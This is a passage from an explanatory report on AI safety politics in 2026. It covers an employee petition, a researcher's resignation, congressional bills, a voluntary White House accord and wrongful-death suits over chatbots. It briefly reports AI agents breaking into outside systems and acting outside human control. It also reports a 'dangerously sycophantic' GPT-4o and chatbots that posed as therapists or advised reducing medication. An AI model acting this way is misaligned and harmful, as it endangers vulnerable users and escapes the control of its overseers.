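In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help make it possible to slow AI development. A researcher's public resignation in September then brought their worries to Congress's attention. By early December Congress hadn't passed an AI safety law, and the companies had signed a voluntary accord that created no legal duties.

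### The petition

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

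The signatories wanted a way to slow AI development in case the technology advanced faster than its developers could handle. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. They named no particular tools, but one might be a reliable way to check whether a rival is secretly training a model it has promised to postpone.

The petition had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, and the total later reached 1,171. The organisers give no totals by company. The table covers the 20 people they list first, who are probably the best known, so it isn't a representative sample of the signatories.

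| Company | Names among the first 20 | Most senior |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| OpenAI and its foundation | 4 | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist |
| Google | 4 | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind |
| Meta | 3 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI |
| Thinking Machines | 1 | John Schulman, chief scientist |

Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the 2026 petition, which makes it an unusual case of employee influence. Google's staff wrote to Sundar Pichai about Project Maven because they disagreed with him and he could end the contract. A chief executive signed the 2026 petition alongside his own staff, and nobody threatened to resign if the request failed.

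### Why they asked the government

The signatories wrote that competition puts intense pressure on each company and each country not to slow down alone. A simple game with two companies shows how this pressure works.

Companies A and B compete for a market worth 100. Each can pace itself, taking extra time for safety, or race. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Racing also makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe would wipe out both companies' profits. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pace, 20% if one races and 30% if both race. The table gives each company's expected profit.

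| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A 45, B 45 | A 16, B 64 |
| A races | A 64, B 16 | A 35, B 35 |

If B paces, A expects 45 from pacing (a 90% chance of keeping 50) and 64 from racing (an 80% chance of keeping 80). If B races, A expects 16 from pacing and 35 from racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and expect 35 each, although they would each expect 45 if both paced.

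If A's employees persuaded their management to pace while B raced, A would lose 19 and B would gain 29. A government could change both companies' choices with a penalty of more than 19 for racing, but only if it could tell who was racing. If it caught only half of the offenders, the penalty would have to exceed 38. The need to detect racing helps explain why the signatories asked for technical tools as well as rules.

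If the companies agreed among themselves to hold back products, they would risk breaking antitrust law, and each would have to trust the other to keep its word. Even so, Schulman wrote that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

The dilemma also depends on how dangerous the companies think racing is. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 80% when both race, A would expect a payoff of 10 from racing against B and 16 from pacing alone, so it would do better to pace. Someone who thinks the danger is that great has a reason to stop without waiting for Washington. The game also leaves out the other people a catastrophe would hurt. Their losses make the case for pacing much stronger, but a company that maximises its own profit ignores them.

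### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, six weeks after the petition, an Anthropic researcher named Jacob Coxon warned on X that AI developers themselves sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He had quit after four months at the company and given up his equity, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead without acting responsibly and said he was leaving the industry. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) adds that he had worked at the two companies for three years on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model.

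Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was "correct". "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. The News International reported that Hubinger put the chance of this above 10% within a decade and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling systems smarter than their builders. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that human extinction could come within a few years.

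Hirschman worried that people who leave take their objections with them, but Coxon's departure prompted colleagues who stayed to speak publicly. Had Coxon spoken alone, critics could have dismissed him as a new employee who hardly knew the company. Hubinger was harder to dismiss because he still worked there and had nothing obvious to gain from agreeing with Coxon. Nothing indicates that Anthropic punished Hubinger or Marks. Their chief executive had signed a milder version of the same warning, which probably helped them.

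Coxon's resignation got a bigger response from Congress than earlier statements by AI employees had, according to BNN Bloomberg. One reason may be that he gave up his job and his equity, whereas signing a petition that one's employer endorses requires little sacrifice. Another may be that his message, about people dying, was simpler than the petitioners' request for governance tools. The timing also helped, since AI agents from several companies had recently broken into outside systems, including Hugging Face.

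Within days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, while Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" that would let AI flourish. Legislators were mostly responding to posts on X, and nothing indicates that Coxon or Hubinger testified before Congress. At a hearing, members could have asked Hubinger how he arrived at 10%, and the companies could have answered him under oath.

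Congress also had little time. The House planned to meet for only four more days before the November elections, and its Republican leaders wanted to use some of that time for a bill on data centres. Solender reported that many Democrats were already talking about AI as a task for 2027.

### What Congress had before it

Federal legislators had spent more effort on stopping state AI laws than on writing a national one. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opposition to the ban was weaker than the vote suggests, because some of its supporters, including Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had campaigned for it, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

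By autumn 2026 members of Congress had many proposals to choose from.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main content | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Jay Obernolte (R) | Audits, and three years of preemption | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Lori Trahan (D) | Public safety frameworks, a federal AI security office, and three years of preemption | Introduced, revised outline in November |
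| Senate plan on catastrophic risk | Talks between John Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D) | A duty of care, power to block releases, and preemption | No bill |
| Federal testing programme | Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department tests of advanced AI, including for loss of control | Sponsors pressing for a vote |
| Kill-switch bill | Ted Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | A human-operated off switch, and power for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns | Introduced |
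| AI Safety Board bill | Mark Warner (D) | A federal AI safety board | Blocked in the Senate |
| Pause on advanced AI | Bernie Sanders (I) and Greg Casar (D) | A pause, and a ban on superintelligence | Announced in September |
| Select committee on AI | Ruben Gallego (D) | A Senate committee that could subpoena executives | Resolution filed |

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) calls Obernolte and Trahan's bill the broadest of those before Congress in September. Like SB 53, it would require large frontier developers to publish catastrophic risk frameworks. Its main addition to the state law would be the new office in the Commerce Department. Trahan wanted the office there so that the public could see its work, rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus".

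In return, states would lose their power over AI development for three years. If the bill became law in early 2027, it could suspend SB 53 after little more than a year in force and the RAISE Act almost as soon as it took effect. This seems a poor trade if the federal duties are about as strict as California's, but a better one if the office can test models and check what companies publish. Some safety advocates and Democrats oppose the bill because of its preemption clause. Trahan has said the bill should "just be the start".

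The Senate plan would give officials more power over individual models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes terms that Reuters learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

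This duty resembles the one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The power to block a release would matter more to a company than the fines in either of California's bills. If a new model adds 5% to each month's revenue, as assumed earlier, a three-month block would cost the hypothetical market leader with $24 billion in annual revenue $300 million, or 300 times SB 53's maximum fine. The company would lose that money even if it later won in court.

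Senators often try to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which avoids days of debate but fails if a single member objects. A Republican blocked Warner's AI safety bill this way, and Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Two of his other bills passed, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax agency.

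### How the Senate talks stalled

Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had not published or introduced a bill when several news reports treated their plan as one. The News International called Cruz a co-sponsor on 12 September. Three days later Thune, the Republican majority leader, told reporters that he was still working with Klobuchar on the plan. On 29 September Cruz said, "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". The negotiators may have had private drafts, and nothing indicates that they published or introduced one later.

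The talks went from promising to stalled in less than three weeks. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. The next day, her article *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* described disagreements over how far the bill should go. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections was "essentially shut". Cruz and Klobuchar then both confirmed that the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

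The hardest question was who would test the models. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Republicans stressed the industry's role. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's claim that AI danger was a hoax but still wanted companies to write the first rules, some of which Congress could then turn into law. Who does the testing matters because a power to block unsafe models is of little use if officials know only what the developer's own tests show.

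Preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, made agreement harder. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations. She opposed preemption unless the federal standard was strong and included independent testing. Meeting her conditions would have required Republicans who mainly wanted to eliminate state laws to accept more federal regulation than they liked. Cruz's committee needed time to settle this, but he had already cancelled a drafting session before the August recess to concentrate on child safety.

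President Trump's opposition may have mattered most. He called the warnings a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said companies could regulate themselves. So Republican senators had little reason to spend the last days before an election on a bill that the House might ignore and the president might veto.

### The White House accord

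On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. The administration calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence because Trump had ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for all artificial intelligence.

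Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the terms in detail. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models commits to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They must cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and make sure that models don't hack into other systems.
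2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time, but promised to keep them in any case.

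If the companies do all this, the accord will go further than California's SB 53, which doesn't require outside audits. But the terms include no deadline, no test of an auditor's independence and no duty to publish the findings. An auditor chosen by the company could examine only a narrow part of its work, as METR and Redwood Research had to do at OpenAI.

The board committee is a weaker safeguard than it may appear. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Altman and used it in 2023, but pressure from staff and Microsoft led them to reinstate him. The accord doesn't give its committees any power that those directors lacked.

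Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump described it as "morally binding". A company that broke its promise would mainly risk embarrassment, though California's attorney general might be able to sue under SB 53's ban on false statements if the company told the public that it had all four layers in place when it didn't.

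None of the four layers concerns the speed of development, which was the whole subject of the employees' petition. The accord also does not commit the government to any international effort. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

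The accord fits the administration's earlier policy. In June Trump had signed an order for a voluntary review of frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that 17 months earlier he had revoked President Biden's order, which imposed requirements on developers. At the White House in September, Trump also said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This sounds somewhat like the idea behind Warner's bill, but if the board exists only by presidential order, another order can abolish it.

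### What the companies did themselves

The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. Altman also said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reported. The delay might spare its managers some pressure from shareholders, but OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who will also want a return.

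Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. On 30 November his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

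The delay probably won't slow global AI development much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI development, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its competitors haven't promised a similar delay. Anthropic is roughly in the position of a company in the two-company game that paces while its rival races.

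The delay could also have benefits besides postponing dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model harder to steal, the model will be safer even if every competitor carries on as before. The announcement also shows that a leading developer can voluntarily delay a major training run, which makes it harder for the others to claim that they can't. It is much too early to tell whether any will follow.

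In the same essay Amodei outlined what he wanted Congress to require of frontier developers:

- Mandatory risk assessments and outside testing.
- Evaluators who work inside the companies.
- Government power to block risky training.
- A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

The power to block training would go further than the Senate plan, which concerned releases. A model can do harm before its release if it escapes from a test or someone steals it, so blocking it only at release may be too late. The proposed wait is also about four to six times as long as the one Anthropic imposed on itself. The longer wait makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma, since a company can accept a much longer wait if its competitors must wait too. Amodei opposes a general pause.

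### The arguments against a federal law

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. Capture happens when companies get rules that serve their own interests, such as rules that make it too expensive for newcomers to compete. A large developer can afford evaluators and compliance lawyers more easily than a small one can. A long wait between generations could also protect the leaders if the rules kept every developer at its current position.

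This objection is weaker if the law covers only the most capable models, because most small companies would be exempt. The wait would set the leaders back most, since they have the strongest models to use in developing the next generation. The evidence is better for a different kind of capture, in which companies support a weak federal law to get rid of stronger state laws. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and some state laws would have been overridden. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, according to The Next Web. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called imprecise.

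Companies that oppose regulation try to influence the government too. The Straits Times reported that MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, got some of its biggest individual donations of 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. This doesn't prove that donations produced the voluntary accord, and Amodei signed it even though many of Trump's allies dislike him. But companies can benefit from having no law as well as from a new one, so concerns about capture apply in both cases.

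Johnson's main objection was that America would "lose our edge to China" if it stopped developing AI. This is a serious argument against the pause that Sanders wants. If the American lead is only a few months, waiting 60 to 90 days before each generation might also use up much of it. But publishing safety frameworks or letting officials test a finished model need not delay development much, so the objection is a poor argument against either. The petition's signatories recognised the problem and asked for an international effort, but they did not explain how the United States would persuade China to join or check that it complied.

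Some opponents, including Johnson, say the warnings are exaggerated. Another, a senior Democrat, told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage a person's credibility. Their doubts have some basis, since Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement and no experiment can measure the chance of human extinction. Researchers at AI companies may also overestimate how powerful their own work will become.

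Coxon gave up equity to make his warnings, which makes it harder to believe that the warnings are a "sick conspiracy", as Trump put it. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though this is weaker evidence than it sounds because companies list every danger they can think of to avoid investor lawsuits. A legislator could also support outside testing without believing in the extinction risk, because AI agents had already broken into other companies' systems, and The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier.

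Trump also argued that the government already has tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. This is partly true, since prosecutors can charge people who use AI to commit crimes, and attorneys general can investigate developers, as California's was doing. But it is unclear which federal law would let officials stop a release because a model had failed a safety test. The Senate negotiators would have had little need to discuss that power if the government clearly had it.

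### Where federal law stood in early December

The elections brought no quick agreement. On 27 November, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) summarised New York Times reporting that support for regulation was growing but committees were fighting over who should lead. Faisal concludes that these fights, not policy, were blocking a law. Policy seems to have been an obstacle too, because Cruz and Klobuchar had disagreed for weeks about what the bill should contain, and Trump opposed the whole idea. Gallego's proposed select committee would help with the dispute over who leads, but its members would still have to decide who tests the models and what happens to state laws.

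Obernolte and Trahan released their revised outline of the FRONTIER Act in November. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the candidates for Senate majority leader on 19 November, asking them to take up AI safety on their first day. Nothing indicates that Congress had passed any of the proposals by early December, or that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had introduced theirs.

Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto any bill the new Congress passes, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, giving developers another state law to obey and more reason to ask Congress for a single national law.

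## Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

Since October 2024, families have been suing AI companies over deaths they link to chatbots. Liability ought to work best for harm like this, where the victim and the company are easy to identify.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Users of the Character.AI app talk to chatbots that play characters, such as figures from television series. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and became deeply attached to one of the characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

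Garcia claimed that the app was defectively designed and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers, had been negligent and was liable for wrongful death. She also alleged deceptive practices, because many characters claimed to be real people and some posed as therapists. She sued Google because the founders had worked on similar technology there, and because Google had supplied their start-up with computing power and agreed in August 2024 to a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's model and rehire them.

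The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of it go ahead in her *Order* of 21 May 2025. A judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

The companies' main defence was that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. Conway agreed that they could rely on their users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". The companies had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining how words strung together by a language model express anybody's ideas.

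FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a case summary by a free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis cursory and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The objection is serious because a court that held a company liable for a chatbot's dark conversation might have trouble explaining why a dark novel is different, though one difference is that a novel can't respond to a reader who says he is in danger.

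The companies also argued that strict product liability applies only to products, and that Character.AI was a service. Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for her complaints about ideas expressed in the conversations. This distinction will be hard to apply in practice, because a feature that interrupts talk of self-harm is part of the design but is triggered by the content of the conversation.

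Section 230, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what other people post. The companies did not rely on it in their motions to dismiss. It fits chatbots poorly because they compose their own replies. Even social media companies, which carry other people's posts, have had trouble using it against claims about design. In Judge Carolyn Kuhl's *Minute Order* (2026), a California court rejected Meta's attempt to reopen the question shortly before a trial.

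Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and others like it (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The families had sued in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and the companies did not disclose the terms (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). No jury heard Garcia's evidence, and other courts don't have to follow Conway's ruling.

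Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Anyone with a new claim against it will probably have to compete with its other creditors. This makes Conway's rulings on Google more valuable to future plaintiffs. She held that Google, which can afford to pay, could be liable as the maker of a component and for aiding and abetting the start-up.

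### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for homework and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Tech Justice Law Project's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, as well as unfair business practices. It also includes a wrongful death claim, which seeks compensation for the family's own loss, and a survival action, which covers claims Adam could have made himself.

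The case is about GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, and that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't. According to Futurism, the Raines added an allegation in October that OpenAI had relaxed its published rules for such conversations at least twice, in May 2024 and February 2025. Their lawyers said this changed the case from one about recklessness to one about intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages (Ostrovsky, 2025).

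In November 2025, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI blamed misuse, because its terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. OpenAI reportedly also invoked Section 230.

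The terms of use seem a weak defence, and disputing causation is a much better one. Manufacturers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee, and a company that builds a system to flag messages about self-harm has foreseen that users will send them. Minors can also cancel most contracts under California law.

### Proving a design defect

Among other changes, the Raines want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when the user discusses methods of self-harm, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. To win on strict liability, they could argue that ChatGPT was defective without this feature. California law gives them two ways to show this.

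They can try to show that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, an argument described in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Few parents would expect a homework helper to continue such a conversation. But OpenAI could reply that the public has no settled expectations about a technology this new and complicated, and the court may then require the second test.

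Under the second test, if the Raines show that the design caused the death, OpenAI has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

1. Whether the feature was feasible. OpenAI could already detect these messages. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, so it could evidently refuse some requests automatically.
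2. What it would cost other users. Suppose the system flags 1,000 conversations, and 50 of them involve someone in immediate danger. Ending all 1,000 cuts off 950 other people, including novelists and worried friends. It could also leave some of the 50 more isolated. A version that keeps talking, refuses to discuss methods and offers a human counsellor might be a better design for the Raines to propose.
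3. Whether it would have prevented this death. The family must show that it probably would have.

The third is the hardest to prove. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Some of them would die whatever ChatGPT did, so it isn't enough to show that someone used ChatGPT before dying.

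The standard of proof also produces odd results across many cases. Suppose the feature would have prevented 30 of 100 similar deaths, but nobody can tell which 30. Each family can show only a 30% chance that it would have helped, so all 100 lose, and the company pays nothing for 30 preventable deaths. If the feature would have prevented 60, all 100 families could win. Real cases aren't this uniform, because the transcripts may show what was happening in a particular person's final days.

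Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, for which others are rarely liable. A California appeal court held in 1960 that someone who intentionally causes serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide, while someone who is negligent is liable only if the victim couldn't control the impulse. The Raines' change to alleging intentional misconduct might therefore help them on causation as well as damages. But relaxing a safety rule isn't the same as intending to cause distress, and they would have to prove that intent.

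### Why an internal warning can decide a case

A plaintiff can prove a design defect under strict liability without showing that the company knew about it, but knowledge matters for most other claims. Negligence requires that the harm was foreseeable, and a failure-to-warn claim requires a risk that the company knew of or could have discovered. Punitive damages in California require clear and convincing evidence of something like conscious disregard for safety. An engineer's memo describing the danger, together with a manager's reply telling her to launch anyway, could establish foreseeability, knowledge and conscious disregard.

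Garcia's case against Google shows how employees' safety warnings can be used as evidence against their employer. Garcia alleges that in 2021 Google cited its safety policies when it refused to release an early chatbot that the founders of Character.AI had built there. Google's researchers had warned that users might read too much into a chatbot's words, and their caution may have kept a risky product off the market that year. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Conway held that Google's internal reports could support an inference that it had such knowledge, if they said what Garcia alleged.

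Later suits against OpenAI rely heavily on what insiders said. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of GPT-4o testing into a week. It quotes an employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." It also quotes the memo in which Ilya Sutskever accused Altman of lying.

These quotations differ a lot in their value as evidence. A judge might exclude Sutskever's memo, because Altman's candour with the board has little to do with whether GPT-4o was safe for a teenager. The employee's remark about testing is more relevant. Seven suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning too eager to agree with its users (MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). A document supporting that allegation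 would be the most valuable evidence.

### Where the cases stood in December 2026

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined Raine with 11 other California cases for pre-trial work and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, had appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits on 1 December. None of the suits appears to have reached a jury.

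The newer cases involve a wider range of harms. One family alleges that their daughter, who had epilepsy, died after ChatGPT advised her on reducing her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A North Carolina couple is suing Google over a version of Gemini on their 13-year-old daughter's school laptop (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

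State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and its Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable. Eight more states sued on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). These states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. A state that sues over misleading claims may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is the hardest thing for families to prove in their own lawsuits.

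### AB 316 and the AI LEAD Act

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. For example, OpenAI couldn't escape liability by saying that ChatGPT had decided by itself what to tell a user.

This would have made little difference to Garcia or Raine, because neither defence depended on that argument. AB 316 expressly lets companies dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was at fault. The law may matter more when an AI agent does something nobody asked it to do.

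The federal AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin (D-Illinois) and Josh Hawley (R-Missouri), would change more. They introduced it about two weeks after Garcia told senators about her son's death. Her written *Testimony* (Garcia, 2025) drew on documents from her lawsuit. The bill would define AI systems as products and let victims and attorneys general sue developers in federal court, so companies could no longer argue that a chatbot is a service. It would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability, which would weaken the defence OpenAI based on its terms of use.

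The bill would let states adopt stronger protections, unlike the federal AI bills that would override state law. But it would not resolve whether a chatbot caused a death, and Californians might still prefer their own state's law, which makes the company justify its design. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

### What the companies changed, and why

The companies have made several changes to their products without a court ordering any of them.

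| Date | Outside pressure | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI announces protections for minors and pop-ups that direct users to a crisis line |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue, with wide press coverage | OpenAI promises further safeguards the same day |
| September 2025 | Federal regulators open an inquiry into companion chatbots, and bereaved parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces a system to estimate users' ages, and launches parental controls on 29 September |
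| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose banning them for minors | Character.AI announces on 29 October that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |

The Raines' suit very probably hastened OpenAI's parental controls. The controls were among the changes the family had demanded, and OpenAI announced them a week after the suit. But the suit's effect is hard to separate from that of the press coverage, because reporters got much of their story from the complaint. The family might have achieved something similar by taking the same transcripts to a newspaper.

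Legislators probably influenced Character.AI's ban on teens talking to its chatbots more than lawsuits did. It came a year after Garcia sued, but a day after the senators proposed their own ban. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, mentions both lawsuits and regulatory pressure. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, though a defendant has a reason not to say that a lawsuit made it change a product.

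Companies also improve their products for other reasons. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that it flattered them too much. OpenAI says GPT-5, which it released shortly before the Raines sued, is less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

A California rule of evidence could discourage such improvements. Most American courts don't let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove that the original product was defective, because companies might then hesitate to improve their products. But California's Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that this protection doesn't apply to strict product liability. The Raines may therefore be able to show a jury OpenAI's parental controls as evidence that a safer design was possible all along.

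### Features and frontier models

All these changes concern how companies treat the users of a consumer product, especially children. There is no public evidence that any of the suits led a company to delay or cancel the training or release of a more capable model. OpenAI has released several such models since the Raines sued. It did withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but by then it had newer models, and it said few people still chose the old one.

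Liability could still affect release decisions if a jury found that OpenAI was negligent in shortening its testing. If OpenAI lost all 33 coordinated suits and the average award was $10 million, it would owe $330 million, not far below its maximum fine under the EU's AI Act. A one in ten chance of losing every case would have an expected cost of $33 million, three times the profit assumed earlier from releasing a model a month early. But this would affect a release only if the company expected the suits when it set the launch date, and they arrive a year or more later, if at all.

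Some plaintiffs are now trying to influence AI development more directly. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa's suit includes a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. In November 2026 four non-profits asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business over incidents in which AI agents acted outside human control (Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). With an injunction, a court could order a company to change its future conduct rather than only pay damages for what it has already done.

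### Delay and confidential settlements

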